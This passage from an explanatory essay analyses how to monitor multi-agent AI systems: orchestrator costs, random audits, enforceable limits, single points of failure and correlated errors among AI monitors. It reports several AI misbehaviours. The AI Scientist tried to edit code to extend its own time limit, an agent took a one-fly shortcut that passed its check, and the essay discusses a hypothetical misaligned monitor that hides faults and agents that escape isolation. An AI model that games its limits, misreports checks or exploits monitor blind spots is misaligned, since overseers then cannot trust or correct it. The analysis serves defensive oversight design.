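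That is useful for a filter that takes little compute, but the filter was compared with another classifier, so conversations that both missed don't count. Anthropic also concedes that people who try to evade the safeguards may escape notice. Recognising a harmful request is also a different skill from recognising one's own mistake. The copying subagent would have to suspect a fault in an export that appeared to have worked.

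### How much coordination costs

An orchestrator that checks its subagents' work uses time and tokens they could have spent working. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with the same token budget. Using nine models from 2024 and 2025, they tested 260 combinations of task set, model and arrangement.

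| Arrangement | Turns per task | Extra turns | Extra work from coordination failures (single agent = 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent subagents, results simply joined | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Subagents that debate with one another | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Central orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator plus messages between subagents | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

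On average, central coordination restored the success rate that independent subagents had lowered, but it took almost four times as many turns as a single agent to reach about the same result. The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where subagents could study separate sources, a central orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, it lowered the rate from 57% to 28%. In one team, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked the inventory and a third made the item, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

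Kim and colleagues report error amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4. These measure extra work, estimated from the tokens in the agents' records, rather than how many times more mistakes a team makes. They estimate that teams fail tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. Their average success rates imply ratios of 1.18 for independent subagents and 1.01 for a central orchestrator. The work-based measure also didn't predict success once they had controlled for the other features of each arrangement.

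*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the two figures next to a simple model in which each of *n* subagents makes an error with probability *p*, and the whole task fails if any error survives. The chance of failure is then at most *n* times that of one subagent, so a ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 subagents. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents in their main experiments, so the 17.2 figure must measure something else.

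The model still helps us think about overload. It assumes that a central checker catches a constant share of errors, however many subagents it checks. Suppose each subagent has a 5% chance of making an error and the checker catches 80% of the errors in what it reads. The chance that the whole task fails is then as follows.

| Checking | 20 subagents | 40 subagents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 87% |
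| Checker reads everything | 18% | 33% |
| Checker has time for only 20 subagents | 18% | 71% |

With 40 subagents, an overloaded checker loses most of the benefit it would have had with enough time.

An orchestrator can also run out of context space. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which four subagents were restructuring part of a program. Running three of them in parallel took about 12 minutes instead of about 25. The orchestrator suggested checking on the subagents, but its tool fetched one subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, when one line would have been enough. A second check did the same.

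The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context, so it processed them again on every later turn. If a 40,000-token transcript stays for 50 more turns, the model processes 2 million tokens of old material. Garg is more concerned about attention, because the model has to find what matters in a growing amount of text. This fits the finding that monitors cite correct evidence less often in long sessions.

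Garg's account covers one incident. The claim that the status checks used more tokens than any duplicated work came from the orchestrator, and he had no token counts to test it. He now prefers two to four subagents at a time, merges tasks that need the same understanding of the code, and tells the orchestrator not to fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question. He tuned these rules to one model and doesn't present them as universal.

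His experience complicates the case for a wide view, because the orchestrator had access to everything its subagents did, and using that access made its own work harder.

### What human overseers face

People read much more slowly than models. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of a five-agent system that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this one question. A person auditing them would have to read 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour.

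Checking only the answer is faster but can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked.

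Asking for approval at every step doesn't solve the problem, because people stop reading the requests. Garg considered making his orchestrator wait for his approval before starting subagents, but dropped the idea because he expected to approve the requests automatically. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it proceed without approval more often. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

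Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Passi and Singh write that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its overseer grows complacent. They recommend showing people a few signals that reveal a problem in time to act, and giving them the authority and working hours to respond.

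One such signal in the laboratory was a plot of two leg positions. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher could glance at the plot and see whether the agent was still analysing a walking fly. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent shifted its labels by a single video frame because one programming language counts from zero and another from one.

### Random audits

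If a company can't read every record, it can inspect some at random. How many it needs to inspect depends on whether it wants to deter misconduct or find it.

For deterrence, let G be what an agent gains from a shortcut that nobody discovers. If an audit reveals the shortcut, the agent loses that gain and pays a penalty F. With audit probability *q*, the shortcut is worth

(1 − q) · G − q · F

on average. It doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means

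q ≥ G/(G + F)

If the gain is 10 and the penalty 90, auditing 10% of the work is enough. If audits reveal only 80% of shortcuts, the company has to audit 12.5% (10% divided by 0.8). If they reveal only 10%, it has to audit everything. It also has to audit everything if there is no penalty beyond losing the gain.

A developer can apply this during training by auditing a random share of attempts and subtracting points for shortcuts. It won't restrain a subagent that is already running and doesn't respond to penalties, and it won't prevent unintentional mistakes.

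For those, the company needs enough audits to find the fault. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of *k* similar faults, it must inspect a share of at least

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

This is about 3% if the fault occurs 100 times, 26% if it occurs 10 times and 95% if it occurs once. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a copying subagent that regularly skips records, but poor at catching a single disastrous deletion. An audit after the deletion also can't restore the records.

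Which records the company samples matters as much as how many. Suppose each job has four subagents and the company audits each subagent's record independently with a probability of 10%. It will then catch only 1% of the faults that show up only when two particular subagents' records are compared. If it instead picks 10% of the jobs at random and reads all four records in each, it catches 10% of these faults with the same amount of reading. In the Indonesian audits of road building, auditors applied this principle by examining a village's accounts and its building site together.

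### Counting what the subagents share

Many cross-agent checks need only a few numbers. A small program can enforce the one-hour downtime limit by keeping a running total. Before taking the database offline, a subagent requests a number of minutes, and the program either deducts them or refuses. It has to deduct them in advance, because otherwise two subagents could be granted the same last 10 minutes.

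A program like this can handle thousands of requests a second, so there is almost no queue. If 30 subagents each report three numbers, the central monitor reads 90 numbers, whereas 30 records of 50,000 tokens each would total 1.5 million tokens.

Anthropic sells a service that condenses the evidence in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that, for customers who don't let Anthropic keep their data, earlier safeguards screened each request separately, although an attack can consist of several requests that each look harmless. In one operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents. The new service looks for patterns across requests and gives the customer's security team a short case file that contains none of the prompts or replies, which stay in the customer's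 own storage.

A summary can only include what its designer thought of. For example, a total of downtime minutes doesn't show that one subagent stores prices with tax included and another adds the tax again. In the fruit fly task, the summary was correct even though the method was wrong.

### Limits that a program can check

The orchestrator can also give each subtask limits that can be checked without reading the subagent's reasoning, such as a maximum number of minutes offline or a list of tables the subagent may change. Garg, for example, forbids commands that affect the whole code repository while several subagents are working in it, after one of them temporarily set aside uncommitted changes while others were writing files.

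The subagent must not be able to change the limit. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Unlike a limit written in a prompt, one set in the database's permissions holds even if the subagent doesn't cooperate.

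Fixed limits, such as the earlier 15-minute shares of the hour, can be wasteful. The company could instead give each of the four subagents 10 minutes of downtime and keep 20 in reserve. A subagent that reaches its limit has to ask for more, and the orchestrator needs to look at its work only then. This is management by exception without its main weakness, because the subagent doesn't have to recognise the exception when a clock detects it. This method still misses faults that don't use up any measured quantity.

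### Supervising without reading everything

The 2025 Understanding AI essay *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that organisations solved most of this problem long ago. Employers don't read everything their employees write. They give each person only the keys and passwords that person needs, and they require a written proposal and a review before a costly decision. Software companies also test new code automatically, release it to a few users first and keep old versions so they can undo a change.

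The essay argues that some of these methods suit AI agents better than people. A company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, run it in an isolated environment and discard the copy if the result is bad. The writer tried approving a coding agent's commands one by one, but often didn't understand them and soon gave blanket permission for many. The writer found it more useful to limit which files the agent could access. The writer also doesn't expect competition to end human review, because a factory takes months to build and a week spent reviewing the blueprints hardly delays it.

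One reader objected that a capable enough agent can break out of isolation, and that a persuasive enough agent can get humans to approve its plans. The Hugging Face incident a year later supports the first objection, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents involved isolated.

Restricted access also can't prevent misuse of access that the task requires. The deletion subagent needs permission to delete, and its mistake is deleting at the wrong time. The argument about factories doesn't apply to software either, because an agent can carry out a proposal seconds after writing it. And restoring an old version of a program can't undo some harms, such as people having read confidential data. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

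These objections are strongest against relying on isolation and approval alone. The essay's more modest point, that a company can reduce what needs watching, still holds. In the migration, the deletion subagent could have permission only to rename the old tables, and a scheduled program could delete them a month later if the counts match. Renaming the tables too early would do little lasting damage, so the monitor wouldn't have to catch the mistake within seconds.

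## When does a central monitor become a single point of failure?

An overloaded monitor still checks some of the work. But if every subagent depends on one monitor and it fails completely, or fails without anyone noticing, every job is at risk at once. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, mentions this risk as a possible drawback of central orchestration, whose main attraction is consistent planning.

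### Four ways to fail

A central monitor can stop working, make the same mistake repeatedly, act on false information or pursue a goal of its own.

Suppose a monitor is down 1% of the time. On average, 1% of the work goes unmonitored whether 20 subagents share one monitor or have one each. But when a shared monitor fails, all 20 subagents go unmonitored at once. If they have separate monitors that fail independently, at least one monitor is down 18% of the time, but it is practically impossible for all 20 to be down together.

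The company has to decide beforehand whether the subagents wait or carry on when the central monitor is down. Waiting delays the work, but carrying on means nobody checks the deletion of the old customer records. The monitor may also hold information that exists nowhere else, such as the running total of database downtime. If it restarts with the total at zero, it could grant the same hour twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an orchestrator's failure affects more of the system than a worker's, and therefore rates saved state and the ability to replay earlier steps as more important for reliability than another worker.

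A working monitor can still repeat the same mistake across jobs. If it treats the message "The export finished" as proof of a complete copy, it will approve deleting the originals in every migration where the export tool skips records. Giving each job its own monitor doesn't help if all the monitors run the same model with the same instructions. A central monitor is easier to fix, because a single correction applies to every job.

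A central monitor can also reason soundly from false information. The checking subagent might report that all 100,000 rows match after comparing only a hundred. A monitor that relies on this report may approve the deletion, the switch to the new application and the closure of the old server. A central monitor is better placed than a local one to discover the error because it can compare the report with the subagent's record, but it may miss the error if it doesn't make that comparison.

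A misaligned monitor, one whose goals conflict with the principal's, might be accurate in nearly every case and fail only where failing serves its goals, so a high detection rate in tests is weak evidence that it can be trusted. The damage it could do depends on its powers. If it can only read, it can stay silent about a fault, much like the colluding supervisors in Tirole's model. If subagents need its approval, it can also block good work. If it holds their passwords, it could delete the records.

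Even a central monitor that works perfectly concentrates sensitive data. Its archive may contain customers' names and passwords that the subagents' tools printed in their logs. If 20 subagents can each open a different system, a leak from the archive could expose all 20 systems, while a leak from one subagent exposes only one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks on how well they covered nine categories of risk, and data leakage had the second-lowest average score. An AI model drafted the list of risks and an expert then reviewed it, so the ranking is only a rough guide. The company can reduce the danger of a leak by giving the monitor no passwords and by sending it record counts instead of the records themselves.

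### What a second monitor adds

The obvious remedy is redundancy, which means adding a second monitor to catch faults the first one misses. If each monitor misses 5% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of faults.

But both monitors may miss a fault for the same reason, perhaps because they read the same incomplete log. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat redundancy, and that the nuclear industry has led the study of them since a 1975 reactor safety report.

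Suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses have a common cause. That cause defeats both monitors on 1% of faults. Each also misses another 4% independently, so the pair misses about

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0116

or 1.2%, almost five times as many as two independent monitors would. A third monitor with the same weakness reduces this only to about 1.0%, and no number of further monitors can bring it below 1%. Halving the share of misses with a common cause does more, because the original pair then misses about 0.7%.

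The result also depends on how the company combines the monitors' verdicts. Suppose each monitor also flags 5% of good actions, and a fifth of these errors have a common cause too.

| Rule | Faults missed | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 5% |
| Two monitors, stop if either objects | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| Two monitors, stop only if both object | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Three monitors, stop if at least two object | 1.5% | 1.5% |

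It is reasonable to stop an irreversible deletion if either monitor objects, because a false alarm delays the work by an hour, while a missed fault loses the records. For a reversible edit, the extra false alarms may do more harm than the faults would.

A second copy of the same monitor mainly protects against outages. It has the same blind spots as the original, and if the original is misaligned, the copy probably is too. The company needs a second monitor that makes different mistakes, which is hard to find.

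### How often models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third by chance. In another set of 349 models answering harder questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

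When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or, in the larger set, had the same basic architecture. More accurate models shared more of their errors even after accounting for these similarities. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. Goel and colleagues, whose AI judges favoured models with mistakes like their own, also found that among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as capability rose, even between models from different developers.

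A monitor that reviews subagents' answers will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that AI judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't show how often two models err on the same case, though. A monitor that can only approve or object has just one wrong answer available in each case, so redundancy depends on how often the monitors err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this for AI judges choosing the better of two responses. They calculated the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together.

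If two monitors each miss a share *p* of faults and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a share

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

The last column of the table applies this formula to two monitors that each miss 5%, using the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured. "Open-weight" models can be downloaded by anyone, and the ones here are fairly small. "Frontier" models are among the most capable available.

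| Judges | Error correlation | Faults both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| One frontier, one open-weight | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| Open-weight | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| Frontier, different companies | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (average of pairs) | 0.56 | 2.9% |

The earlier assumption that a fifth of misses have a common cause was therefore about right for the small models but too low for the best ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With errors this correlated, a second monitor would catch only about 40% of the faults the first one missed, compared with 95% if its errors were independent.

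Pairing a frontier judge with a much weaker model can result in slightly fewer shared errors than pairing it with another frontier judge. The six frontier judges in the study were wrong on about 11% of the examples, and the open-weight ones on about 34%. Based on these averages and the correlations in the table, two frontier judges from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3% of examples, compared with about 4.8% for a frontier judge and an open-weight one. However, the open-weight judge would disagree with a correct frontier judge on about 29% of all examples, and somebody would have to settle each dispute.

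Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *n* judges is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 examples, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. People often disagree about these examples too, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings.

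*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models got 84% of the questions right on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, so the vote often overruled a correct minority. A company that uses several monitors could therefore investigate even a lone objection instead of letting a majority vote discard it.

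Imperfect redundancy can still be worthwhile. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers wrote separate versions of the same missile-defence program. They used AI agents to write 48 versions and ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, taking the majority output of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed.

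Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, a panel of monitors is unlikely to notice a missing step if it checks the work only against a plan that omits it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about any group of models, and says that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence. It recommends remeasuring error correlation whenever a model changes.

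Checking whether two monitors fail independently can take more than 100 known faults. If each monitor misses 5% of faults, both would miss about one of the same 100 if a fifth of their misses had a common cause, and probably none if their misses were independent. A company couldn't tell the two cases apart from that result. With 1,000 faults, the expected number missed by both is about 12 with the common cause and 2 or 3 if the misses are independent.

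### Faulty workers and faulty orchestrators

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared how six systems with different arrangements of agents performed when they made one agent in each produce errors. The systems used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and the tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

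| Structure | How the agents communicate | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | A higher-level agent directs or judges others, who talk to one another | 5.5% |
| Flat group | All agents talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The apparent advantage of a central orchestrator comes from tests in which the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a programmer or a debater. In the two hierarchies, the agent that produced the final result was sound. The experiment therefore shows that a sound agent at the top can often repair a faulty worker's errors, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the agent at the top is faulty.

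Huang and colleagues think the hierarchies did well because the higher-level agent saw several answers to the same subtask. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a different part of the job doesn't have this advantage. In the database migration, only one subagent copies the records, so there is no second copy to compare with the first.

A smaller test did put the fault higher up. MetaGPT, a chain, scored 22.0 on programming with a faulty product manager, which hands out the work, and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. Camel, a flat group, scored 25.3 when the faulty agent gave the instructions and 29.3 when it followed them. The faulty instructor did more damage in both systems, but each gap amounts to only seven or eight of the 164 programming problems, and neither system was one of the hierarchies.

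A newer experiment found almost the opposite ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, so that messages arrived late, incomplete, corrupted or not at all. Flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

Almost all of this advantage came from the step where agents hand their evidence to whoever checks it or makes the decision. Flat groups had another route for delivering that evidence. In one set of tasks, flat groups succeeded at least 94% of the time when the handoff message went missing, while chains and hierarchies always failed. When disruptions came earlier in the work, the three structures did about equally well.

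The two experiments' results are more consistent than their rankings suggest. In the 2024 hierarchies, the higher-level agent had several answers to compare, while in the 2026 hierarchies it could lose its only evidence in a single message. In both experiments, the structure that did best had more than one route for information, whether or not it had a centre. Among failures that Zhou and colleagues could compare directly, switching to a flat group fixed 19% to 27%, while switching to a better model fixed at most 4.5%.

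They also found that about a fifth of failures gave no immediate sign. The share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. If the checking subagent's report loses the line about the 400 missing records, the rest can still look like a complete report.

This experiment doesn't test a faulty orchestrator either. The faults affected messages, not agents, and Zhou and colleagues did not disrupt the controller's first message because losing it could have prevented the work from starting.

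Failures at the top also appear in studies of ordinary runs. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes failures in four kinds of task more to the orchestrator losing overall direction than to weak tools. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports coordination failures in 1,702 records of agents' debates. In 1,379 of them, a moderator, supervisor or final selection step chose badly, failed to resolve a conflict or made an error worse. That count may overstate how often failures start at the centre, because it includes cases where a moderator failed to correct another agent's mistake.

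### What goes wrong without a centre

In 856 of the same 1,702 records, the agents flipped between positions or lost a stable shared direction. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that flat groups leave decisions unmade because they lack clear leadership.

Without a central monitor, there may be nobody who sees the whole system. In the earlier example of two subagents with a backup each, a monitor watching only one subagent could only guess whether exactly one backup survived. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem with the screens on which people approve agents' actions. One screen may show the three tools that agent A uses and another the four that agent B uses, but no single screen shows the chain that runs through both agents. Before the attack on Hugging Face, different teams at OpenAI had different pieces of the evidence.

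There may also be nobody with the authority to stop the whole job. Suppose each of the four migration subagents has a local monitor that can stop only that subagent. The copying subagent's monitor sees it garbling names and stops it. If the deletion subagent waits only for the copying process to end, it may then empty the old tables. The monitor acted correctly, but stopping only the copying subagent made the situation worse.

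The subagents could try to agree among themselves on when to stop, but that can be slow and uncertain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a classic result from distributed computing that no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement among the remaining machines if messages can take any length of time and even one machine may crash. Practical systems avoid this problem by assuming some limit on delays. According to the paper, dividing work among agents can also lead to unclear ownership, outdated information and conflicting changes.

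### Sharing control

A company can keep a central monitor without putting it in charge of everything, by giving more monitors the power to stop work than the power to approve it.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local monitors that can halt work | Dangerous single actions, even if the central monitor is down or misaligned | More false stops |
| A central monitor that sees all subagents but can't overrule a local halt or approve irreversible steps alone | Faults spread over several subagents | Reading time, and sensitive data in one place |
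| A second monitor with a different design and different evidence | Blind spots and false information that affect the first monitor | A second system to run, and disagreements to settle |

If any of 20 local monitors can stop the whole job, and each does so wrongly in 1% of jobs, false alarms interrupt about 18% of jobs. Letting each monitor pause only its own subagent and the steps that depend on it would limit the disruption. The monitors would then need the part of the plan that lists those steps, or they could repeat the mistake with the garbled names.

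Huang and colleagues compared two setups that are close to local and central checking. In the first, every agent had instructions to challenge the work it received. In the second, an additional agent inspected and corrected every message. The table shows scores for a chain of three programming agents, whose score was 76.2 when nothing was wrong.

| Protection | Faulty programmer | Errors added to its messages |
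|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Every agent can challenge | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| One inspector | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The inspector and the challenges each worked better against a different kind of fault, and using both worked best in each case. With a faulty programmer, the combination recovered 96% of the lost performance. But no test used a faulty inspector, which could have damaged every message because the inspector could rewrite them all. A safer version would flag messages without changing them. That would also keep the subagents' original work for later evaluation, though someone else would have to do the repairs.

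Even without sole control, a faulty central monitor can stop all the work if it is able to halt jobs. The company therefore needs a person who can restart the work and has enough information to judge whether the halt was justified. If the central monitor goes down, reversible work could continue under the local monitors while irreversible steps wait, because nobody would be checking for faults between subagents.

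It may be easier to give the second monitor different evidence than to find a truly independent model for it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports a test on payment approvals. At equal safety, requiring approvals based on two separate sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

The second monitor could be a simple program instead of a language model. A program that counts the rows in both databases takes little compute and can't misread a report. It would miss a copy with the right number of rows but garbled names, which a language model comparing a sample might catch. Because the program and the language model check different things, they are less likely to miss the same fault than two language models reading the same log.

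For the migration, the company could require both the program and the central monitor to approve the deletion, and let any local monitor delay it. If either approval is missing, the old tables stay in place, which may mean paying for another day of storage. But applying the same rule to thousands of reversible edits would stop the whole job whenever one monitor was down.
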